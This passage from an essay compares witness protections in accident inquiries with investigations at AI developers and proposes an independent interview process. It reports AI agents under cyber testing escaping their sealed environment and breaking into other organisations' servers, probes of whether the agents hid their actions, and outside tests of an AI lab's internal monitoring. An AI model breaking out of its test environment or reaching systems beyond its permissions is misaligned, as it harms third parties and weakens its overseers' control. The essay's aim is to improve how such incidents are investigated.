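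Workers nevertheless criticised the company. They described pressure to keep aircraft moving and said managers had given them unfamiliar work without enough training. The NTSB's final report, adopted in June 2025, gave Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause. Only one member of the door team had opened a plug before, and he was on holiday when somebody opened this one.

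Investigators never established who that was. Someone on the team may have known and been afraid to say, but that is a guess. The interviews took place months after what may have seemed a routine job, so the person could have forgotten it. Investigators also may not have found the right person to ask. Boeing had recorded over its security footage, which might have identified the person.

The same caution applies to Homendy's letter. She had long experience of such investigations and her concern was reasonable, but she was predicting what workers would do. The published interviews are frank enough to show that publicity did not silence the whole team, though we cannot tell from them whether a worker who criticised the training left out something about his own part in the job. The NTSB did not need to know this for its main finding, because it could establish that the training was inadequate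 without knowing who had touched the bolts.

### The Washington collision, 2025: an elbow at a public hearing

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The NTSB interviewed controllers and then held a public hearing from 30 July to 1 August. The NTSB's *DCA Midair Collision Investigative Hearing* (2025) lists five panels on subjects including the helicopter's altimeters, air traffic control and the organisations' safety management.

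NTSB board members and staff questioned the witnesses, who testified under oath. FAA employees sat on panels with more senior FAA officials, separated from them only by the space between their chairs. Reporters and relatives of the dead were watching, and nobody could promise the witnesses confidentiality.

On the second day, Homendy announced she was changing the seating. According to NOTUS's *Federal Agencies Are Fighting Over What Went Wrong With the DCA Crash* (2025), she said a supervisor had "elbowed an FAA employee mid-sentence" and the employee "had stopped speaking as a result". She wanted witnesses to "feel safe in providing us answers". ABC News' *NTSB questions flight training procedures during hearings over January plane crash* (2025) reported that some of the panel then switched seats.

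Someone saw the supervisor elbow the employee, who then stopped talking. Her inference that the elbow caused the silence is very plausible, given the timing. But she did not know what the employee had been about to say, or whether the supervisor wanted to hide a fact, correct a mistake or let someone else answer. Moving the chairs was sensible whatever his reason, because it stopped him from doing it again, though he could still hear every answer.

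Other FAA employees spoke bluntly with their superiors nearby. Bryan Lehman, who managed the radar facility that directs aircraft towards the airport, said a request to reduce the number of arrivals per hour "died right there". According to The Air Current's (2025) running log of the hearing, board member Todd Inman asked Lehman what the NTSB might have missed, and Lehman returned to the rejected request. He also called the FAA's voluntary reporting programme for controllers "obsolete" and "ineffective", and complained that nobody had listened when he said so before.

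Lehman's testimony suggests that employees can sometimes speak openly in front of their employer. But he was a manager who had already made his criticisms inside the FAA, so repeating them revealed little that his superiors didn't know. He was also describing other people's decisions. A controller who had to admit his own mistake, or report a shortcut that his supervisor tolerated, would have taken a greater risk.

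Staff had also warned the FAA about helicopters. A working group of airspace users had asked the agency to mark danger areas, known as "hot spots", on its helicopter charts. Katie Murphy, who oversaw the charts, testified that the charting standard did not allow for them and mentioned another meeting where people could make suggestions. Homendy, furious, said that everybody in the tower had been telling the FAA there was a problem, and that the agency had responded by transferring people out.

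If employees believed that last accusation, it may have discouraged them more than the elbow did. But the investigators' own chair made the accusation, and the log does not establish why the FAA moved anyone. The hearing also exposed a dispute over records. Homendy said the FAA had taken six months to settle who was on duty that night. The agency replied that it was handling hundreds of requests outside its normal procedures.

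The NTSB adopted its final findings in January 2026. In its statement of probable cause, the board included among the factors that the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and had failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The board also found that the FAA had not properly used its safety management system to deal with risks managers already knew about.

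These findings rest largely on warnings staff gave before the accident, many of them in writing. Investigators could find the warnings in memos and meeting records, and ask managers about them, without persuading a frightened witness to disclose anything new. Better witness protection alone would not have prevented this collision, because people had already spoken up and the FAA had not acted.

### What nobody can learn from these cases

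Nobody knows what the silenced FAA employee would have said in private, or what Ham would have told the *Columbia* board in front of television cameras. Each witness gave evidence under only one set of conditions. To measure the effect of those conditions, investigators would need the same person's answers under another set, without the first interview influencing the second.

Comparing inquiries does not reliably show whether a promise of confidentiality makes witnesses more candid. The *Columbia* board promised confidentiality, but it also had its own staff, many surviving e-mails and witnesses who worked for a government agency. The Upper Big Branch investigators questioned miners while prosecutors prepared criminal cases. If one group of witnesses was more candid, the difference could have come from the promise, the threat of prison or what the witnesses knew.

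Investigators also choose which interviews to describe. They remember the engineer who finally explained why nobody pressed for pictures, and they have good reason to mention him when Congress asks for the transcripts. They have no such story about the witness who kept quiet despite the same promise, because they usually don't know that he did. Confidentiality makes this selection problem worse, because an investigator can credit a finding to it while outsiders can't read the interview to see whether the witness was reluctant at all.

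Some failures are also more likely to become known than others. People know about the elbow because it happened at a public hearing, and about Baxter's objections because MSHA released a transcript. If a supervisor frowned at an employee during a closed interview, it might go unrecorded. Open inquiries may therefore seem to have more interference than closed ones only because outsiders can see it.

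People can quote selectively even from a full transcript. The controller who was working both aircraft on the night of the Washington collision told investigators that he had been "fine" handling two positions at once, but had thought about asking for help. Homendy cited his rating of the workload, about four out of five. A former tower manager defended the staffing, saying that enough controllers had been available. A reader who saw only one of these statements would get a misleading idea of what the controller had admitted.

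Closed files may already contain a better comparison. Ham and other shuttle managers spoke to reporters in July 2003, after the board had begun taking confidential testimony. Someone with access to both accounts could look for facts that a manager told the board but left out in public. The US military's paired investigations provide more material, because some witnesses speak first to the safety board and later to the legal one.

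Researchers with permission to read both sets of interviews could count the admissions that appear only in the first set. Witnesses might forget details or get legal advice between interviews, which would make the result harder to interpret. The researchers would also have to publish totals without identifying anyone. But they could compare the same people's accounts of the same accident, which none of these four inquiries allows.

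## When an AI developer investigates its own staff

Most of those interviewers did not work for the witness's employer. The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI, so after an incident at an AI developer, the first person to interview an engineer is likely to be a colleague.

Suppose a developer is testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, can break into computers. An engineer builds the sealed environment for the test. One item on her checklist is to confirm that the agents can't reach the internet. The results are due before a decision about releasing the model, and her team lead points out that the safety team approved the same setup last month. She ticks the box without checking. Over the weekend the agents get out and break into another company's servers. On Monday a researcher from the safety team asks her what happened.

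### What the interviewer has at stake

The researcher may be the wrong person to interview the engineer, even if he is fair and careful. They both answer to the same chief executive. If he owns shares in the company, a finding that it ignored a known danger could cost him money. His team also approved the environment, so a full answer from her may show that one of his colleagues missed the fault. She has to decide whether to give him that answer, knowing that his team may review her next project.

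In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists independence among the things that outside evaluators need. It means that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. No developer's own safety staff could meet that standard, because the developer pays their salaries.

Unlike the aircraft technician, the engineer has no licence to lose, but she may forfeit shares she would have received by staying. If she is in the United States on an employer-sponsored visa, she generally has at most 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor or leave. She may also fear the police. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according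 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Reviews without blame

Software companies have long questioned their own staff about failures, and many hold a blameless review, or post-mortem, after a serious outage. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and Google's engineers described theirs in a 2016 book on keeping large systems running.

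The people involved first write a timeline of what each of them did, saw and expected to happen. They then look for conditions that made a mistake likely, such as two commands with similar names or an alarm that goes off so often everyone ignores it. They agree on repairs, assign each one to someone, and circulate the document so other teams can learn from it. Throughout, they assume that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had. An engineer who deleted a database can say so, because the company has promised not to punish her for explaining how it happened.

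Investigating internally has advantages after an AI incident. A colleague knows what the engineer's checklist was for and which parts of it people take seriously. He can read the code and the chat messages that afternoon without negotiating a contract, and if other test environments have the same open connection, he can have them shut down within the hour.

Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests shows how quickly insiders can investigate. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its records, and by 30 July it had published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. An outside body might still have been negotiating confidentiality terms. Anthropic found the incidents by reading transcripts of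 what the models did, which doesn't require anyone to be candid but can't reveal whether an engineer had unspoken doubts about the test environment.

Blameless reviews work best when failures are frequent, nobody is hurt and the repair is obviously in everyone's interest. Engineers can then see how colleagues who admit mistakes are treated, and learn whether to believe the company's promise not to punish them. A serious AI incident may be the first of its kind at the company, so nobody would know whether the promise will hold once customers, prosecutors and reporters are involved. The written review may also become evidence in a lawsuit.

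The review also lacks most of the protections that accident investigators use. The engineer's manager may be at the meeting, and her whole team will read the document. She has to rely on the company's promise not to punish her, which the company can interpret as it likes. The phrase "sensibly, on the information they had" clearly covers a mistyped command, but it may not cover ticking a box she knew she shouldn't tick.

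People also tend to tell their employers less than they tell outsiders, as the survey of Australian police officers found. An AI engineer might be more open about a technical fault than a police officer would be about depression, but she would probably be less open if the fault led back to the interviewer's own team.

### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the inquiry worked. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

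The two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents, such as how they had reasoned and whether they had concealed anything. OpenAI chose the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded related events before and after those dates, as well as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence.

That leaves out most of what an accident investigator would want to ask the staff. The Decoder reported that at least a week passed between the agents' first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models had carried out the attack. An investigator would ask who saw something odd during that time, whom they told, and why nobody stopped the test, but METR had not agreed to look into those questions.

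METR asked to speak with researchers who were investigating the incident, and spoke with nine in some depth. The researchers gave their impressions of the agents' behaviour and explained how OpenAI had put together the data that METR was using. METR found them forthcoming. These conversations resemble an accident investigator's talks with the airline's own investigators more than an interview with the technician. A researcher explaining how he selected some transcripts has much less to hide than the engineer responsible for sealing the environment, so the researchers' openness is weak evidence that the engineer would be open too.

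When METR describes its setup, it does not say whether a manager or company lawyer sat in on any of the conversations. It also describes no promise to the researchers about what OpenAI would learn of their answers. Readers therefore can't tell whether the conversations were private, so they can't attribute the researchers' openness to privacy.

METR protected the researchers by attributing their remarks to "one researcher" or "multiple researchers" without naming them. This would hide a speaker from the public, and perhaps from OpenAI too if the remark was general enough.

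The notes were less well separated from the company. The visitors wrote part of their first draft on site, and the next morning OpenAI sent it to their outside accounts along with material they had collected. OpenAI therefore had at least some of their work before it reached their own accounts. By contrast, the *Columbia* board had refused to keep its files on a NASA-owned computer system.

OpenAI also reviewed drafts before publication and could remove any non-public information. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work even if OpenAI objected. It also tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to mark removals, and it reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This safeguard is useful to readers but doesn't protect witnesses, because the company has already seen the unredacted draft. A manager who reads that draft may recognise an engineer's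 complaint even if it is never published.

The visits did show that outsiders can push for better evidence. OpenAI first gave METR about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. METR tested how complete they were by trying to trace a sample of the agents' messages back to the agents that wrote them. It could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI ran a larger check and put the traceable share at roughly 30%. It then supplied a much fuller set of about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search whose terms METR knew. With these, METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. If METR had settled for the first set, it would have missed most of the relevant activity.

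METR could count missing transcripts because the messages existed whether or not OpenAI handed over the matching record. An investigator has no equally simple way to check whether they have met the right nine people, because an engineer whom nobody names leaves no similar gap in the records.

METR wrote that its judgment about drafting and redactions was affected by concern that a harsh process might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders again, though it stands by its conclusions. It made a similar admission about its earlier cross-company study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, where it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. An organisation that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to soften what a witness says about her managers, even if it never reveals who she is.

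### Desks at Anthropic

METR's July 2026 proposal for investigating such incidents calls for more than METR got at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, it includes interviews with staff, full transcripts, the ability to run the models involved, and searches of their training data. The main aim is to learn what drove a model's behaviour and how training produced it, so staff are included chiefly as people who understand the model. Investigators would address whether managers had told staff to hurry only indirectly, by asking which safeguards were active and whether the planned repairs would work.

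In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team employee-level access. The team has company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

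METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report five days later, but had agreed to do it under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The new terms are still a clear improvement for an employee thinking of talking to METR, because a company that can block a report can suppress her evidence after she has taken the risk of giving it.

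UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. This removes the engineer's worry that she will break her confidentiality agreement by describing the test environment, but it doesn't stop her manager from asking what she said or dismissing her over the box she ticked.

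The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Evaluators who sit in the company's offices and use its laptops will find it hard to keep interviews private. Employers can usually inspect the machines they issue, and colleagues will see an engineer who spends an hour at METR's desks. METR could meet her elsewhere and write its notes on its own computer, but its evaluators could easily get into the habit of using the company's systems.

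The limits on METR's access also matter for interviews. NDTV reports that the material METR cannot see includes legally privileged information, customer data and model architecture. If the company's lawyers question the engineer first, after giving the Upjohn warning that they represent the company and not her, their notes will probably be privileged. Even working on site, METR might then be unable to read the fullest account of the incident. It could still interview her, but she would already have given her first account to the lawyers.

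Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but METR has less power. A bank examiner has legal authority to see records, and the bank can't end the examination because it dislikes the findings. METR, by contrast, is there because Anthropic invited it. CNA reported concern among researchers and evaluators that AI companies could have too much influence over such reviews.

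OpenAI went further on 16 November by signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. METR also continues to test systems on site. It reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Such tests complement interviews well because they can reveal a weakness without anyone confessing to it, although they can't reveal why it was left unfixed.

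The table compares these arrangements with the four protections. "Not established" means the published terms described here give a witness no basis for relying on the protection.

| Protection | In-house blameless review | METR at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Colleagues and managers usually read the review | Not established | Not established |
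| Non-attribution | Weak, because the team knows who did what | METR named no researchers in its report | METR writes its own findings, subject to narrow redactions |
| Use restriction | The company's promise not to punish | Not established | Not established; permission to share is a different thing |
| Separation | None | Outside interviewers, but OpenAI reviewed the drafts | Outside evaluators who work in the company's offices |

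None of the three gives the engineer a privilege, because only the law can do that. If the agents attacked a company's servers and that company sues, its lawyers can ask for METR's notes as well as the developer's.

### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws are the main legal protection for AI developers' staff. They protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, so they are a poor fit for an engineer who answers questions about her own mistake.

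California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees who disclose safety problems, and from making contracts or policies that prevent such disclosures. The employee must reasonably believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

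The engineer would face several obstacles. The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher clearly qualifies, but someone who builds test environments might have to argue that they do. An intrusion into another company's servers may also fall well short of a catastrophic risk. She would have a better case if the developer had ignored its own published safety framework, because the Act requires large developers to follow theirs.

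The engineer's protection also depends on whom she tells. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. An in-house safety investigator could well qualify, but METR, as a private nonprofit, doesn't appear to. The law may therefore protect her more clearly when she talks to the colleague whose team approved her work than to an independent outsider. California's general whistleblower statute might help her if she reports a breach of some other law, but it too mainly covers reports to government and to people inside the company.

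A protected disclosure doesn't excuse the conduct it reveals. The developer may not dismiss her for reporting the open connection, but it may dismiss her for ticking the box on the checklist if it can show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so even without her report. The checklist with her name on it would help the developer show this.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. The channel might have helped a worried colleague of hers before the incident, but an investigator who arrives afterward needs someone he can question.

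The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would go further than California's law by protecting contractors as well as employees. It would also cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. A worker who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Workers could not waive these rights by contract.

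That last provision addresses agreements like those the news site Vox reported on in May 2024. According to Vox, OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise in writing never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. An engineer who remembers this may doubt that a law will help if her contract appears to forbid talking. But the bill, like SB 53, covers retaliation for disclosing, and doesn't make what she says inadmissible in court or keep it from her employer.

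European rules are more useful to a witness in one respect, because they impose a legal duty of confidentiality, which neither METR arrangement has established. The EU's AI Act applies the Union's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and that protection took effect in August 2026. It covers former staff and contractors as well as employees. Whoever receives a report must keep the reporter's identity from everyone except the staff authorised to handle it, unless she agrees or the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case.

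The directive also lets a company hire an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. A developer with staff in Europe could appoint an independent investigator to that role. An engineer who spoke to the investigator would then be making a protected report, but only if her account concerned a breach of EU law. A skipped check might not be a breach, and she can't be expected to know whether it is when the interview starts.

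### A public board for AI incidents

A public investigation board could offer witnesses protections that neither an employer nor a nonprofit can, because a legislature could write them into the board's statute. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued since 2016 for a National Algorithms Safety Board, an independent body modelled on the NTSB.

The NTSB already does this work for one kind of accident, self-driving car crashes on public roads. It investigated when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, because the death happened on a public road. The agency examined the company's decisions as well as the software, and found that inadequate safety risk assessment at Uber had contributed to the crash. If the same engineers had been testing AI agents that broke into computers, no federal safety board would have been responsible for questioning them about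 it.

The closest American precedent for a board on computer failures is discouraging. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board, also modeled on the NTSB. It couldn't compel testimony, and some of its members came from technology companies. It still produced a severe report in 2024 on security failures at Microsoft, which had cooperated voluntarily. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. Witnesses can't rely on long-term promises from a board whose members a new administration can dismiss so quickly.

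An AI board would therefore need its own statute, with the power to compel answers, since a developer facing a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer its staff for interviews. The statute would also need a rule like Canada's or Australia's against using those answers to punish the witness. If it instead copied the NTSB's public docket, an engineer's manager could read her interview within the year. Finally, the board's members would need some protection against dismissal by the government that appoints them.

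There are reasonable objections to having a board investigate. Few people understand these systems well enough to do the work, and developers pay them far more than a government can. Some evidence would be secret for national security or commercial reasons. A board might also be too slow for models that change every few months. The hardest practical problem is that an AI incident, unlike an aircraft crash, may be visible only to the company, and a board can't interview anyone about an event it hasn't heard of. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, but many of its definitions require death or injury, so they may not cover an intrusion that hurt nobody.

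None of these objections supports leaving the interviews to the employer. Several also apply to METR, which is short-staffed and relies on what the developer chooses to reveal.

### One design, from contract to report

Until such a board exists, a developer could get closer to the four protections by contract. Suppose the engineer's company had signed such a contract the year before with a nonprofit that holds no shares in the company.

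The company pays in advance for several years and can't end the contract during an inquiry. It promises not to use anything an employee tells the interviewer in decisions about her job, pay, shares or visa. The contract lets employees enforce this promise themselves, because otherwise only the nonprofit could complain about a breach, and it may want the contract renewed.

On Monday the company shuts down every similar environment and preserves its records. The company's engineers continue the technical repair. The outside interviewer can ask them for help with the logs, but she doesn't let them question the staff for her.

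She then chooses the witnesses. Software records make this easier than in a hangar, because they show who edited the environment, who approved it and who launched the test. She adds other people from the group at random, because managers asked to nominate witnesses tend to suggest senior people who speak well, even when the managers have nothing to hide.

Say the group has 20 people, and four of them know that colleagues routinely tick the box without checking. If the interviewer picks five people at random, the chance that she meets at least one of the four is 1 minus the chance that all five come from the other 16:

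1 − C(16, 5) / C(20, 5) = 1 − 4,368 / 15,504 ≈ 72%

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. With ten interviews the chance rises to about 96%. If managers nominate five people and happen to leave out all of the four, the chance is zero, however well she conducts the interviews. Even if she meets someone who knows, that person still has to decide to talk.

The interviewer meets the engineer away from the office. They arrange the meeting on their personal phones, because colleagues could see it on a company calendar. The engineer can bring a lawyer she chooses, and the company pays the fees. The interviewer explains that the company has promised not to punish the engineer for her answers, but that no law makes the interview privileged, so a court or prosecutor could demand the notes. The interviewer then asks her to describe the week from the beginning.

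The nonprofit stores the notes on its own computers, under a number instead of a name. A gatekeeper keeps the only lasting list that matches numbers to people, a role airlines use when they analyse flight data. Most AI developers have no union to supply a gatekeeper, so the staff could elect a colleague, or the nonprofit could retain a lawyer from outside the company. The lawyer is safer because nobody at the company sets the lawyer's pay. If an analyst later needs to ask witness 7 whether the team lead had seen the checklist, the gatekeeper passes the question to the witness.

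The engineer says that people often tick the box without testing the connection. As with the aircraft work cards, the interviewer can compare the checklists with other records, such as network logs, to confirm this without quoting her. To check that the logs are complete, the interviewer samples from a second source, as METR did with the agents' messages.

The company will want to see the draft report, because it may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but it never sees the interviewer's notes. The interviewer first removes any phrases recognisable as one person's. A named security reviewer then reads the draft before anyone else at the company, and may not discuss it with the managers of anyone interviewed. If the interviewer removes a passage at the company's request, she discloses this in the published report.

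### Where the design would fail

Many of these protections fail in a team of four, because colleagues can easily work out who said what. The interviewer can still question all four for the same length of time, so that nobody can infer anything from a long meeting. But choosing witnesses at random doesn't help, because she needs to speak to everyone.

The gatekeeper also has less power to protect witnesses on a small team than he appears to. He can keep the list of names secret, but a manager of four engineers can work out who spoke without it. An engineer on that team needs the promise about her job and the confidence that she could enforce it.

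Even under that promise, the company could discipline her over the checklist if it found the checklist on its own. A stronger contract would rule out discipline for any unintentional error or common shortcut that the inquiry uncovers, no matter who finds the record. Developers might reasonably refuse to extend this protection to someone who opened the connection deliberately or sold the access. Telling a shortcut from misconduct would be as hard as it is in aviation, and the company shouldn't decide alone. It would be fairer to use a committee like those that handle airline employees' reports, where the company, staff and an outsider must all agree.

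A court could still obtain notes that are kept outside the company. The nonprofit might want to promise to destroy them once it has checked its findings, as NASA does with pilots' reports. But after an attack on another company's servers, a lawsuit or criminal investigation is foreseeable, and destroying evidence then could be a crime. The nonprofit would do better to write down fewer names.

The interviewer may also have ties to the witness or the developer, because AI safety is a small field and people move between developers and the organisations that assess them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. The witness may have shared a house with someone at the interviewer's organisation, or hope to work there. The interviewer may expect to apply for a job at the developer one day. The interviewer should disclose these ties to the witness at the start, and the witness should be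 able to ask for someone else without giving a reason.

The contract also depends on the company being willing to be investigated. After a serious incident, a developer may be less willing than when it signed, and it can obstruct the work without breaking any clause, by sending logs late or having its lawyers interview everyone first. The nonprofit has no subpoena power, though it can publish a complaint.

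Even so, a developer could adopt most of this without waiting for legislation, and some parts take almost no effort. The interviewer can use her own laptop, ask who else will be in the room, and put the answer in her report. The company can tell its staff in writing, before anything goes wrong, how it will and won't use what they say.
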